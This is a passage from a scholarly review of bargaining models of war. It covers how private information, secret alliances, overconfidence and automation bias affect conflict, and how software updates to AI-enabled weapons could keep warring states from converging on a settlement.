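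Bas and Schub build a measure of this kind of uncertainty that covers any number of states and gives more weight to the more powerful ones. They calculate it for the whole international system and by region, dividing the world into five areas and adding the major powers and any neighbours of the two states in question. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that when uncertainty in the system rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. The expected number of new conflicts in a year falls from around 11 to less than 1.

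The regional effects are in the same direction but less consistent. The expected number of conflicts in a region falls to about a quarter of its original level, but the effect on the likelihood of any particular conflict is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

The fall from 11 conflicts a year to less than 1 seems too large for caution alone to explain. A measure of the whole system changes slowly, so it may also reflect other differences between historical periods, such as the spread of nuclear weapons or the end of colonial empires. The study controls for distance, types of government, rivalries, alliances and shared borders, but these controls do not capture everything that changed between periods.

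The measure may also mix uncertainty about the outcome with the attacker's odds of winning. In the example with four equal states, those odds are both less certain and worse. If the other states are equally likely to join either side, the attacker's average share of the total strength is 0.5, compared with 0.7 when it has 30 units. It might hold back simply because it is less likely to win.

The costs of war could also explain this result. A war that draws in several strong states is likely to be expensive, and Bas and Schub include high expected costs in their theory. Higher costs widen the bargaining range, which would make peace more likely even if no one disliked uncertainty. The result is good evidence that states fight less when powerful outsiders might intervene, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about the outcome restrains them.

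### Equal power as a stand-in

An older approach uses the balance of power as a proxy for private information. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) starts from an ultimatum model of bargaining and argues that one state is likely to know much more than the other about the odds of victory when the two are about equally strong. In his statistical analysis, equal power is associated with a higher probability of militarised conflict.

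The argument has some mathematical basis. Suppose A has 10 units of strength and B appears to have 10 as well, but B is 20 per cent stronger than it looks. A estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, when it is actually about 0.45. If B appears to have only 1 unit and is again 20 per cent stronger than it looks, A's estimate is 0.91 and the correct figure is 0.89. The same percentage error in judging B's forces therefore makes A's estimate wrong by almost three times as much when the two sides appear equal. This also gives some support to Blainey's claim that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace.

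Equality in military capabilities shows how much an error about the odds of winning would matter, but not whether either state has made one. Two equal states that inspect each other's forces may know the odds very well, and a state much stronger than its rival may have no idea what that rival is hiding. Bas and Schub consider relative capabilities and similar proxies imprecise and theoretically inappropriate indicators of uncertainty.

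Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, makes the related objection that studies of equal power treat all evenly matched pairs as alike, although a pair of small states and a pair of great powers may have very different forces. Crisher argues that uncertainty about the costs of fighting determines how likely conflict is within such pairs. If so, some of the danger that Reed attributes to hidden strength may come from something closer to hidden resolve.

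### How badly the usual index predicts disputes

Most studies of the balance of power measure power with the *capability ratio*, which is one state's score on the composite index divided by the two states' combined score. A good measure of military strength should help to predict who comes out ahead in a dispute, but Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, find that the capability ratio does so barely better than random guessing.

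The Russo-Japanese War suggests why. Russia had far more people, soldiers and steel than Japan in 1904, so an index built from those totals would have favoured Russia. It would have left out Japan's hidden advantages and the distance of the battlefield from Russia's main centres.

Carroll and Kenkel use machine learning to build a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data as the usual ratio. It predicts the outcomes of disputes an order of magnitude better than the ratio does, which shows that the data contain useful information the ratio leaves out. But the ratio predicts almost nothing, so the score may still leave most of the outcome unexplained. The score is also trained on past disputes, so it can capture little about a weapon that no one has used.

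How a study measures power can change its findings. Carroll and Kenkel used a new score for power to repeat a 2008 analysis by Reed and others of power and the division of benefits between states. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits is much stronger than its rival. This fits poorly with the idea that evenly matched states are the most dangerous, and looks more like the starting point of Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which a state would rather fight than accept what it has. In repetitions of 18 other studies that had controlled for power, the new score usually fitted the data better.

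Bas and Schub's secret-alliance study calculates each state's chance of winning from the same composite index, so when the two chances sum to 1.3, that figure may differ a good deal from what the two governments believed. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, which might partly explain why the degree of optimism has such a weak effect. The presence of a secret ally does not depend on the index, so the simpler comparison is probably more robust, though it is also more exposed to the problem of why states sign such pacts.

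### Measuring doubt itself

Some researchers try to measure what people knew. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, derive their measures of uncertainty from publicly available estimates of national military capabilities. Disagreement between published figures could reveal uncertainty. If one yearbook credited a country with 400 tanks and another with 900, outsiders would evidently know less about its army than about one for which every source gave 600.

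Kaplow and Gartzke use their measures to explain where uncertainty comes from. They argue that it depends on both the country being assessed and its strategic environment. They do not test whether uncertainty leads to war, but their work provides measures that such a test would need. The obvious weakness of these measures is that they rely on yearbooks, while governments have better sources. A rival's spies may know a state well even when the public does not. Sources may also agree on a figure only because they copied it from one another.

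In the research summary *Are You Certain?*, Schub uses declassified documents from Cold War crises to measure how certain American officials were about an opponent's military characteristics. He finds that certainty is associated with peace when the officials had good grounds for it, but not when they were more certain than the evidence justified, an error known as *overprecision*. He expects this error to be most likely when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials in charge of diplomacy take no part in the estimates.

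That result is useful because it separates how much a government knows from how much it thinks it knows. An average over both kinds of certainty could show no effect. But the documents cover only the American side, and mutual optimism depends on the beliefs of both sides. If Washington were confident and Moscow doubtful, the two would be mutually optimistic only if Washington's confidence exceeded Moscow's doubts.

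Another approach tries to infer uncertainty from the pattern of conflicts. *Uncertainty and International Conflict* assumes that two unseen processes lead states to start conflicts, one producing information problems and the other commitment problems. Researchers see only whether a conflict began, and estimate how much each process contributed. This method has the advantage of treating the two causes together, but its results depend on which facts the researcher assigns to which process. A rival's rapid growth, for example, could be assigned to either, since it could make the rival both harder to assess and more threatening in the future.

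### Why the findings differ in sign

The findings are easier to reconcile when they are set out by what each stand-in measures:

| Stand-in | What it mainly captures | Association with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Secret allies | Strength that one side knows about and the other does not | More disputes |
| Political change in a rival's ally | Doubt about whether the ally will help, and how much | More conflict |
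| Equal power between two states | How much a misjudgement would matter | More disputes in Reed's analysis, but sensitive to how power is measured |
| Equal power among many states | How many ways a war could turn out | Fewer disputes |
| Well-founded certainty among American officials | What one government knew | Less conflict |

An even distribution of power appears twice in this table, with opposite signs. It supposedly makes private information more dangerous between two states, but seems to make states careful when it extends across the system. Both could be true, since two evenly matched rivals might misjudge each other and still keep the peace because neither can tell which of their powerful neighbours would intervene.

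We would expect some such difference under the bargaining model, because mutual optimism can rule out a settlement, while shared doubt about the outcome need not. So a general finding that uncertainty causes war, or that it causes peace, would mean little unless we knew who was uncertain about what.

Only the study of secret alliances tests the effect of hidden strength at all directly. It finds the effect the theory predicts, but the effect is modest and its cause is open to dispute. Gibilisco and colleagues' warning also applies here. States choose what to hide and what to find out, and the same circumstances that make war likely may influence those choices.

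### From secret allies to secret software

No data set covers AI-enabled forces. The composite index has no component for software, so two states with the same population, industry, army and budget get the same score even if only one has drones that work under jamming. Researchers applying these findings to AI therefore have to argue by analogy, and the best analogy in the statistical studies is secret alliances.

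The analogy holds in one important respect, since a secret algorithm, like a secret ally, can make a state stronger than its rival believes even if neither side reasons badly. If Bas and Schub's result reflects a real effect of hidden strength, it gives some reason to expect more disputes when states hide effective AI systems, but no basis for estimating how many more.

An algorithm's military value is likely to be less stable than an alliance's. An alliance may last for years, and the ally's army changes fairly slowly, whereas updates and countermeasures can quickly change a targeting system's value. If AI secrets become outdated quickly, each may mislead a rival for only a short time. But the state holding one would also have reason to use its advantage before it disappeared, a pressure that an ally with a ten-year treaty does not face. A steady supply of new secrets could also keep the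 rival's information permanently out of date.

States also know more about their allies than about untested software. An ally's army may have fought before, and a rival that learns of the pact can look up the army's size. In the earlier example, A has 10 units of its own and 5 hidden ones. If the hidden units are an AI system with an even chance of working, A puts its chance of winning at 0.55 on average instead of 0.6, and A's and B's estimates of their own chances sum to 1.05 instead of 1.1. This assumes that A judges its system realistically. If A is certain that the system will work, the sum stays at 1.1, and A may be wrong as well as B.

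An ally can break its promise if going to war is against its interests, a risk that doesn't arise with software because it has no interests. A government may therefore rely more heavily on a secret system than on a secret treaty, even if the system is less thoroughly tested.

A state that discovers a hostile alliance can look for allies or build up its army, but both take time, and the hostile ally's divisions still exist. A state can repair a software flaw much faster, so by Lindsey's reasoning the owner of a tool that exploits such a flaw is less likely to reveal the tool to get a better settlement.

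Bas and Schub's finding that uncertainty is associated with peace applies even less well to AI-enabled military power. The uncertainty in their study comes mainly from what third parties might do, so the finding does not show that unproven weapons make governments cautious. It would be more relevant if AI made it harder to predict which countries would join a war, or how much their help would be worth, than if a government were unsure only whether its own drones would work.

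Past secret weapons might make a better comparison than alliances because they share more of the relevant features with AI. Researchers could record when a state first had a working version of radar, a broken enemy code or a stealth aircraft, when its rival found out, and whether disputes were more common between those two dates. There may be too few cases for reliable statistics.

Future researchers will find hidden AI capabilities harder to reconstruct than secret treaties. Scholars could read the text of a secret treaty of 1882 almost forty years later and work out who had known about it. To do the same for a targeting system, they would need to know which version an army was using on a given day and how well it worked. That may be impossible unless the army kept the old software and its test records.

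## Experiments on hidden strength and overconfidence

Researchers struggle to show statistically that secrets cause conflict, because governments that expect to fight have more reason to acquire secrets. In a laboratory, they can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which players are strong and who knows it. The players are usually students dividing small sums of money, so these experiments are better for testing whether people behave as the models assume than for estimating how often governments do.

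### Two players who hide their strength

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) reports a laboratory game that closely resembles the models of hidden strength. The 144 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, and they earned $28 on average. In each round, a computer paired them at random and privately assigned each player to be strong or weak. Each pair then had 100 points to divide. If they failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70. A strong player facing a weak one took all 70, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

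If half of all players are strong, a strong player who doesn't know the opponent's strength expects 70 points from fighting a weak opponent and 35 from fighting a strong one, or 52.5 on average. Two strong players therefore want at least 105 points between them to keep the peace, but there are only 100 to divide. No procedure can guarantee peace, as in Fey and Ramsay's theorem. Even the best possible mediator would leave a 12.5 per cent chance of war.

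Casella and colleagues compared three procedures. In the first, players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In the second, they sent the messages privately to a computer, which either proposed a division or ended the negotiation, following rules that everyone could see. In the third, another student acted as the mediator. The players could lie or stay silent under all three.

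| Procedure | War, half of players strong | War, a third of players strong | Weak players who admitted weakness (half strong / a third strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 43% | 51% | 31% / 30% |
| Computer mediator | 45% | 54% | 57% / 64% |
| Student mediator | 50% | 60% | 38% / 49% |
| Computer mediator, in theory | 12.5% | 22% | 100% / 100% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts. But it did not reduce war, because some of the computer's proposals offered strong players no more than they could expect from fighting. When half the players were strong, the computer sometimes proposed an even split to a strong player without revealing whether the opponent was strong or weak. If everyone had told the truth, a strong player who received this proposal could have expected exactly 50 points from war, the same as from accepting it. If four in ten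 weak players had claimed to be strong, the opponent would have been weak slightly more often, and war would have been worth about 51 points. In the experiment, strong players who had reported their strength honestly rejected more than a third of these proposals.

The players lied only a little and lost very little by it, but this was enough to undo most of the mediator's advantage. This is a reason for caution about the game-free results, because real negotiators may do much worse than the best procedure would allow.

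Pairs of strong players fought most often, as one would expect if mutual optimism was causing fights. With other factors held constant, two weak players were 61 percentage points more likely to settle than two strong ones. Weak pairs still fought sometimes, even though an even split was worth more to each player than any war. Some of these players had probably bluffed by demanding a strong player's share.

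The experiment had no version in which the players knew each other's strength, so it cannot show how many of these wars hidden strength caused. People also reject deals because they misunderstand the game or resent an unequal split. The experiment also does not show whether talking helped, because Casella and colleagues treated the rounds without messages as practice and did not compare them with the other rounds.

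### Threats that cost nothing

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011) compared play with and without messages, although its players hid their willingness to fight rather than their strength. A defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decided whether to challenge, and if challenged, the defender fought or gave way. One defender in three preferred to fight. The others preferred to give way, but could gain by fighting early challengers to look tough to later ones.

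The subjects first played without messages. The defender could then send each challenger a message saying whether it would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so a defender lost no reputation by bluffing. Defenders threatened to fight 91 per cent of the time. The share of first challengers who went ahead fell from 83 per cent without messages to 38 per cent after a threat, although the theory predicts that a threat nearly everyone makes should have no effect.

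The effect had largely disappeared by the third challenger, when the defender's past behaviour was a better guide. Weak defenders also became about 16 percentage points more likely, on average, to fight the first challenger after threatening to, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

These results come from 16 challengers and 16 defenders who had all already played the game without messages. Experience could therefore explain some of the change, although Tingley and Walter found little sign of learning in the earlier rounds. They suggest that a threat showed the challenger that the defender understood the game, which was useful because some players did not. *Credible Threats* (2025) also finds that threats deter people in a bargaining experiment, and that people become more willing to punish others at their own expense after making a threat.

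Cheap talk about capabilities may not work as well as threats. A threat may make its sender more willing to fight, but exaggerating a drone's performance does not improve it. In an earlier experiment that Tingley and Walter review, one player knew the size of the prize and the other did not, and the two bargained in much the same way whether or not they could talk. Like hidden strength, the size of the prize affects what both players stand to gain. In another experiment they review, lying improved a player's results in the short term, but opponents later punished it.

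A government that announces a new AI weapon might have some success the first time, when its rival has no record to judge it by. The Tingley and Walter experiment gives little reason to expect that success to last once the rival has seen the weapon in use.

### Hidden information when power is shifting

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) provides the most direct comparison between private information and the commitment problem. In these laboratory experiments, the commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting between the players, however, conflict was not significantly more common with private information than without it.

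This result casts some doubt on the claim that secrecy about AI is the main danger. Rapid progress in AI would shift power and make it harder to measure, so states might face both problems at once. If Quek's result carried over to AI, slowing the shift in power would do more for peace than revealing capabilities.

But the result on private information applies only where power is already shifting. If the shift alone makes most pairs fight, few peaceful pairs are left for private information to push into war. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove that the effect is zero. Quek supplements the experiments with a study of Japan's decision-making before the Pacific War, but Debs explains that case partly by uncertainty about both strength and resolve, so it is open to more than one reading.

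### Players who expect to win

Unlike these experiments, *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, measured whether people overrate their own chances. Before playing, 200 people predicted where they would rank among all the players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th place. Players who later started wars had ranked themselves 60th on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war.

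A player who expects to come 60th expects to beat about 70 per cent of the others. If two such players each treated that figure as their chance of beating the other, their estimates would sum to 1.4. For two players who expected to come 75th, the sum would be about 1.26. If war cost each side a tenth of the prize, the basic bargaining model would allow a settlement only when the sum was 1.2 or less, yet the players who expected to come 75th kept the peace. Either the rankings overstate players' confidence against a particular opponent, or people can settle when they are more optimistic than the model allows.

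The players who expected to do best tended to do worst, so their confidence did not reflect private knowledge of their own skill. Men were more overconfident than women, but among players of the same sex, testosterone levels did not predict how well they expected to do.

The link between confidence and war in this study is weaker evidence of causation than the experimental setting suggests, because the researchers measured confidence but did not assign it at random. An aggressive temperament could explain both the high predictions and the attacks. The study does fill a gap left by histories of overconfident leaders, because it includes people who kept the peace. These people were also overconfident, but less so than those who attacked.

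### Officials who are too sure

Because students may be poor stand-ins for professionals, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They made over 60,000 judgements, including some about the chances of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by a certain date. Friedman tested their *calibration*. A person is well calibrated if statements they consider 90 per cent likely turn out to be true nine times in ten. The officials were "overwhelmingly overconfident". According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the bias was consistent across civilians and military personnel, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans.

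Overrating one's own side leads directly to mutual optimism, but being too sure of a forecast does not. If the evidence implies a 0.6 chance that A wins, and both A and B exaggerate it to 0.7, then B puts its own chance at 0.3 and the two estimates still sum to one.

Overconfidence becomes dangerous when the two sides already disagree. If war costs each side 0.1, they can settle as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.2. When each side has information that justifies an estimate of 0.56, the sum is 1.12 and they can settle. If both double their estimate's distance from even odds, each arrives at 0.62, the sum is 1.24, and they cannot. Private information and overconfidence are therefore not just rival explanations for war, since overconfidence can make private information lead to a war that it would not have caused alone.

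Friedman also found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they were too ready to believe a statement was true. This suggests that the wording of a question could matter. A staff asked whether its own drones will get through might be too inclined to answer yes, and so might a rival staff asked whether its jammers will stop them. Both would then be too optimistic about the same battle. If each staff were asked whether the enemy's equipment would work, the same habit would make both too pessimistic. No one has tested this with two opposing staffs.

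Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. In the example above, training one side well enough to bring its estimate back to 0.56 would reduce the sum to 1.18 and make a settlement possible again. Such training is easy to provide and requires no disclosure and no agreement with the rival, though an improvement in a survey might not last under the pressure of a crisis.

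### Trusting one's own AI

Friedman's questions were not about AI, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how far people trust it in a national security task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents could revise their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

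Respondents who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, an error known as *automation bias*, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. A minister who has read a few briefings on AI might be more likely to overtrust it than a novice or an engineer, though this is an extrapolation because the respondents were members of the public.

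Misplaced trust could create mutual optimism even if the two states had no secrets. Suppose each has 10 units of conventional strength and an AI system that would add another 10 if it worked perfectly. In war, both systems would work 60 per cent as well as that, so each side really has 16 units and an even chance. Each government judges its rival's system correctly but expects its own to be 90 per cent effective. It therefore thinks that it has 19 units against 16, and puts its chance of winning at 0.54. The table shows how the danger grows with the importance of AI if war costs each side 0.05, which makes a settlement possible as long as the sum is no more than 1.10:

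| Maximum strength from AI on each side | Each side's estimate of its own chance | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.09 | settlement possible |
| 30 | 0.57 | 1.14 | no deal |

As with the two general staffs that disagreed about drone swarms, publishing the test results would not necessarily help.

The example depends on each side trusting its own AI more than its rival's. If both expected every AI system to be 90 per cent effective, each would put its chance of winning at 0.5. General enthusiasm for AI might lead governments to deploy it too early, but it would not make them disagree about who would win. Horowitz and Kahn measured respondents' trust in advice given to their own side. They did not ask how well an enemy's system would work, so their experiment supports only the part of the argument about trust in one's own AI.

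### From individuals to governments

Unlike a student at a computer, a government has many people who can correct one another's mistakes, but those people can also reinforce the mistakes. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation study of overconfidence in war, says that individual biases appear, if anything, to be stronger in groups, organisations and states.

Small stakes are a further limitation, since people might think harder when lives are at risk, but this may matter less for the mediation experiment. When some players lied, choosing war over an even split changed a strong player's payoff by only about 1 per cent of the prize. A government in a real crisis could not estimate the value of war that precisely, however high the stakes.

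There seems to be no experiment yet that combines a hidden AI capability with crisis bargaining. One could give two teams of officers AI tools of uncertain quality and let them negotiate over a prize, with war as the alternative. In some pairs, both teams would see the test results for both tools; in others, each team would see only its own results; in the rest, neither team would see any. If teams went to war more often when results were private than when they were shared, secrecy would be the cause. If pairs with shared results also fought often, the experimenters could ask each team to rate both tools to see whether it trusted its own more.

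## What fighting reveals: how expectations converge during war

A government can say that its new weapon works even if it doesn't, but a rival that goes to war with that government finds out whether the claim is true. In the bargaining theory, war can therefore reveal information that talk could not, and the fighting continues until the two sides' estimates are close enough for them to settle. This process is called *convergence of expectations*.

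*Slow to Learn* (2018) describes how the United States tried to reach a settlement with the Taliban between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Afghanistan. The settlement would have kept the Taliban in power, but communication alone could not resolve the Taliban's uncertainty.

If wars start because of private information, they should usually end in a deal once fighting reveals that information. Fearon (2007) notes that most wars between states do end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars. For AI-enabled weapons, the question is whether what the two sides learn in battle would stay true long enough for their expectations to converge.

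### Learning from battles and learning from offers

In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) models a war in which two states, A and B, bargain while fighting over a series of military objectives. In each round, one state proposes a settlement. If the other refuses, they fight a battle, A gains or loses one objective, and the state that refused makes the next proposal. A wins the war if it takes every objective and loses if it has none left. B knows how likely A is to win each battle, but A knows only that its chance is high, medium or low, depending on whether B is weak, moderate or strong.

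A can learn about B's strength from battles, whose results B cannot fake, but those results are partly luck. Suppose A would win a battle with probability 0.6 against a weak B, 0.5 against a moderate one and 0.4 against a strong one, and initially considers the three equally likely. If A then loses six battles out of ten, it should still put the probability that B is weak at about 0.20.

A can also learn from what B accepts and refuses. If A proposes terms that only a weak B would accept, and B refuses, A can rule out a weak B at once. But B chooses its answer, so a weak B may refuse in order to look strong. It then has to fight, and its poor results will gradually reveal its weakness.

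In Slantchev's equilibrium, A first makes an offer that only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, they fight a battle. A moderate B then proposes terms that A accepts, while a strong B makes a demand it knows A will reject. After a second battle, A knows that B is strong and offers terms that a strong B will accept. The war thus lasts at most two battles. A learns mostly from the bargaining, but Slantchev points out that this is partly because his model forces the states to keep making proposals, which real governments at war often refuse to do.

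A battle also changes the military position, even if neither side learns anything from it. Suppose both states know that every battle is an even contest, and A holds three of six objectives. If A wins the next battle, its chance of winning the war rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and it can demand better terms. Slantchev gives this as one reason armies often try to gain ground just before an armistice.

Slantchev's *principle of convergence* holds that fighting stops being useful once it reveals no new information. The two sides need to agree only on how likely each outcome is, so B can settle without believing that it is beaten. By the same reasoning, a state can start a war without believing that it will win. If a stronger rival slightly overrates that state, a short war may be enough to get it a good settlement. Slantchev also finds that the war lasts longer when B's possible strengths are further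 apart, because a strong B then gains more by proving its strength and A gains more by testing it.

Slantchev (2006) withdrew his proof of the two-battle result in a correction with the same title as the original article. He had overlooked that A should infer from an acceptable proposal that B is only moderate, and hold out for better terms. This gives a moderate B less reason to make such a proposal. If it is patient enough, it will instead make a demand A is sure to reject, as a strong B would, and A will learn only from that round's battle. Bargaining may therefore reveal B's strength more slowly than the article claimed.

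### Hidden strength and the length of wars

Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, treats war as a costly process in which either state may collapse militarily at any stage. His model allows either a state's cost of fighting or its strength to be hidden from the other. As Fearon and Jin summarise his results, if only the cost is hidden and the states can exchange enough offers before the first battle, they fight no battles. If strength is hidden, they may have to fight at least one, and the uninformed state learns from both battles and refused offers.

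In the earlier example of the risk-return trade-off, a resolute B will let A have 0.6 of the territory, and an irresolute B will let it have 0.8. If A could lower its demand within minutes of a refusal, even an irresolute B would refuse 0.8 and wait, so A might as well demand 0.6 straight away. A would still prefer this to war, which is worth only 0.3 to it against either kind of B.

In the drone example, where D's chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.7, S can be sure of peace by offering D 0.6 of the territory and keeping 0.4. But if the drones are faulty, war is worth 0.6 to S, so S would regret the offer. S is therefore slow to offer that much, even if the two sides can exchange messages quickly. It has to see some fighting, or a costly refusal to give in, before it is convinced that the drones work. In these models, S can regret an offer that guarantees peace whenever the secret changes D's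 chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war.

Fearon and Jin go further and assume S can also go back on a deal. The ratchet effect then gives a weak D reason to refuse low offers, and S may stop making serious ones. The two sides fight for long periods without really bargaining, until the course of the war convinces S that D is strong and S suddenly makes an offer D is certain to accept.

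Their leading case is a government fighting rebels. Suppose that strong rebels never collapse, that weak ones have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each month, and that the government initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rebels are strong. Suppose also that it will not meet strong rebels' demands until it puts that chance at two-thirds. If the rebels survive, its estimate takes 20 months to get there. The estimate rises throughout the first 19 months, but the government's offer stays the same.

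Rebels' survival for another month helps a government judge their strength only if strong rebels are more likely than weak ones to last that long. Similarly, a year of stalemate on a fortified front would be poor evidence about the quality of an army's targeting software if the army would hold the front with either good or bad software.

### Why the two sides may not move towards each other

*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois 2012) questions whether negotiators would make the gradual concessions that some of these models predict. When states take turns making offers, a state that refuses one must endure more fighting before the next turn, so it has reason to accept tolerable terms now. The paper's model removes that fixed delay by letting both sides make or accept offers at any moment. The rivals then hold to extreme positions for much of the war, each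 hoping that the other will give in. They grow less uncertain as time passes, but they do not use what they learn to narrow the gap by negotiating.

Their model leaves out uncertainty about capabilities, which they say would have required a different treatment of combat. The model is therefore a stronger objection to convergence through bargaining than to convergence through battle. Still, its results are similar to Fearon and Jin's, which do cover hidden strength. In both, two governments may learn a great deal before their public demands change.

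Governments may also avoid talks because offering them can look like a sign of weakness. Mastro and Siegel (2023) model a state whose enemy does not know how much punishment it can absorb and still function. If the state opens negotiations, the enemy becomes more likely to think it is fragile, and may escalate to defeat it. Governments at war may therefore be reluctant to negotiate, even though negotiation is the more informative source of learning in Slantchev's account.

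### What past wars show

The theory predicts that wars become easier to settle as battlefield evidence accumulates. Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) tested this with new data on when each participant suffered its battle deaths, for every war between states in the Correlates of War data set. Earlier work, such as Ramsay's *Settling It on the Field*, had used a sample of battles from twentieth-century wars.

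Weisiger argues that settlement is more likely after more extensive fighting, and that a country is more likely to make concessions when its battlefield results have worsened. A short burst of intense fighting does not have this effect, which suggests that governments don't settle simply because the fighting has become painful. If they did, a burst should make settlement more likely, because it increases the immediate harm of war at least as much as it adds to the evidence.

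The other two findings have more than one possible explanation. Long fighting exhausts armies and treasuries as well as giving each side information. A state that has lost ground may also concede because its position is worse, as in the example with six objectives, without having changed its mind about the quality of either army.

Weisiger also finds that some of the learning happens when leaders change, especially in autocracies. New leaders with no political ties to the person who began the war are more likely to come to power when it is going badly, and more likely to end it. This suggests that a government can receive evidence well before acting on it. A minister whose career depends on a targeting system might explain away its failures for months, while a successor could drop it within days.

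Case studies give a more mixed picture. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2009) traces decisions about ending wars to information about the balance of power and the enemy's resolve, and to fear that the enemy would break a peace agreement. He examines more than twenty cases from wars that include the American Civil War, both world wars and the Korean War. Reiter (2010) describes some of the puzzles that drew him to these cases. The Confederacy turned down Lincoln's peace terms in February 1865, when it had clearly lost. In early 1918, after defeating Russia, Germany did not accept a return to the prewar status quo with Britain and France.

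The Confederate case is hard to explain by optimism, because almost four years of fighting had supplied ample evidence. Reiter's second factor, a commitment problem, may explain such cases better. But he chose these wars partly because they were puzzling, so they may include more failures of learning than a random sample would. Fearon and Jin cite his book, among others, for the observation that war aims are often surprisingly unaffected by battlefield events. In their model, as in the example of the rebels, the sides may be learning even when their aims stay fixed.

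Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) offers a way to reconcile the two pictures. Using statistics on two centuries of wars and nine case studies, he concludes that leaders who wrongly expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few deaths. He attributes the exceptionally long and destructive wars to other causes. If he is right, historians who concentrate on famous wars will underrate how well fighting normally corrects overconfidence.

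### When an update makes the evidence obsolete

All these models assume that what the two sides are learning about stays the same during the war. In Slantchev's model, A's chance of winning each battle is fixed throughout. When weapons depend on software, either side may change that chance during the war by retraining a target-recognition system or finding a new way to jam one.

In the earlier example of the drone swarm, the two general staffs start with Beta(8,2) and Beta(2,8) beliefs, so their estimates differ by 6/(10 + n) after n shared results. They can settle after 20 results, when the difference has fallen to 0.20. In a version where the results come from combat, there are eight engagements between software updates, and each update makes half of the past evidence irrelevant.

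| Time | Usable results | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | 8 | 0.33 |
| After the first update | 4 | 0.43 |
| Before the second update | 12 | 0.27 |
| After the second update | 6 | 0.38 |
| Before the third update | 14 | 0.25 |
| Many updates later, just before the next | almost 16 | 0.23 |

The usable evidence never reaches 16 results because, as the total approaches 16, each update wipes out as many results as the next eight engagements can replace. The disagreement therefore never falls below 0.23, and the two sides cannot settle however long they fight.

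The outcome is sensitive to the numbers. With 11 engagements between updates instead of eight, the two sides would have enough evidence to settle shortly before the fourth update. The next table shows how close their estimates could ever come, for different rates of fighting and different kinds of update:

| Engagements between updates | A tenth of the evidence survives | Half survives | Nine-tenths survives |
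|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Most updates to AI-enabled weapons probably leave earlier combat results informative. A patch that makes a drone slightly better at recognising lorries in the snow gives neither side's staff a reason to disregard what it has seen. A new guidance method that no longer needs a radio link might be an exception, since it would make months of results under jamming largely irrelevant.

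Updates also make what the sides learned from earlier offers out of date. When B refuses terms that only a weak state would accept, A concludes that B is not weak. If B's software then stops working because A has found a way to deceive it, A can no longer judge B's strength from that refusal. An update that only one side knows about creates new private information during the war, and that side has reason to delay a settlement until it has used the update.

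Such wars can still end, because one side may win or run out of money or soldiers. The two sides also learn from fighting about things that no software update changes, such as the size of each other's factories and how much hardship the public will bear. The less a state's strength depends on software, the less an update can disturb estimates of it.

### More data, but for whom?

AI might also speed up learning by producing far more evidence. A battle between armies is a single event with many causes, but a drone force may fly thousands of sorties in a month and record many of them on video, as both sides have done in Ukraine. Software can sort the recordings by target, weather and type of jamming much faster than staff officers could. If there were 1,000 engagements between updates, the two staffs in the example would have more than 20 results within the first day, and even an update that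 made all earlier results useless would delay a settlement only briefly.

But expectations converge only if both sides see the results, and much of this evidence is available to only one side. The side that launched a drone has its video and flight records. The defender can inspect its own damage, but it often cannot tell whether a drone that crashed in a field was jammed, had a software fault or was a decoy.

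Suppose the swarm succeeded in 60 of 100 engagements. If both staffs see all 100, their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by about 0.05. If A sees them all but B can tell what happened in only ten, of which six were successes, A estimates its chance of winning at 0.62 and B estimates A's chance at 0.40. That difference of 0.22 is still too wide for a deal. B could learn something from A's continued confidence after seeing all 100 engagements, but if B thinks A's staff was too enthusiastic about swarms from the start, it will give that confidence little weight.

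Extra data helps most when the enemy can see the results. Both sides can see a strike that destroys a fuel depot. An AI system that plans supply routes or sorts intelligence is harder for a defender to judge, because the defender sees only an opponent who seems unusually well prepared.

### Four days in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended before either side had much evidence to go on. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and the two air forces fought a large long-range battle. Over the next few days, both countries sent many drones across the border and struck each other's military bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

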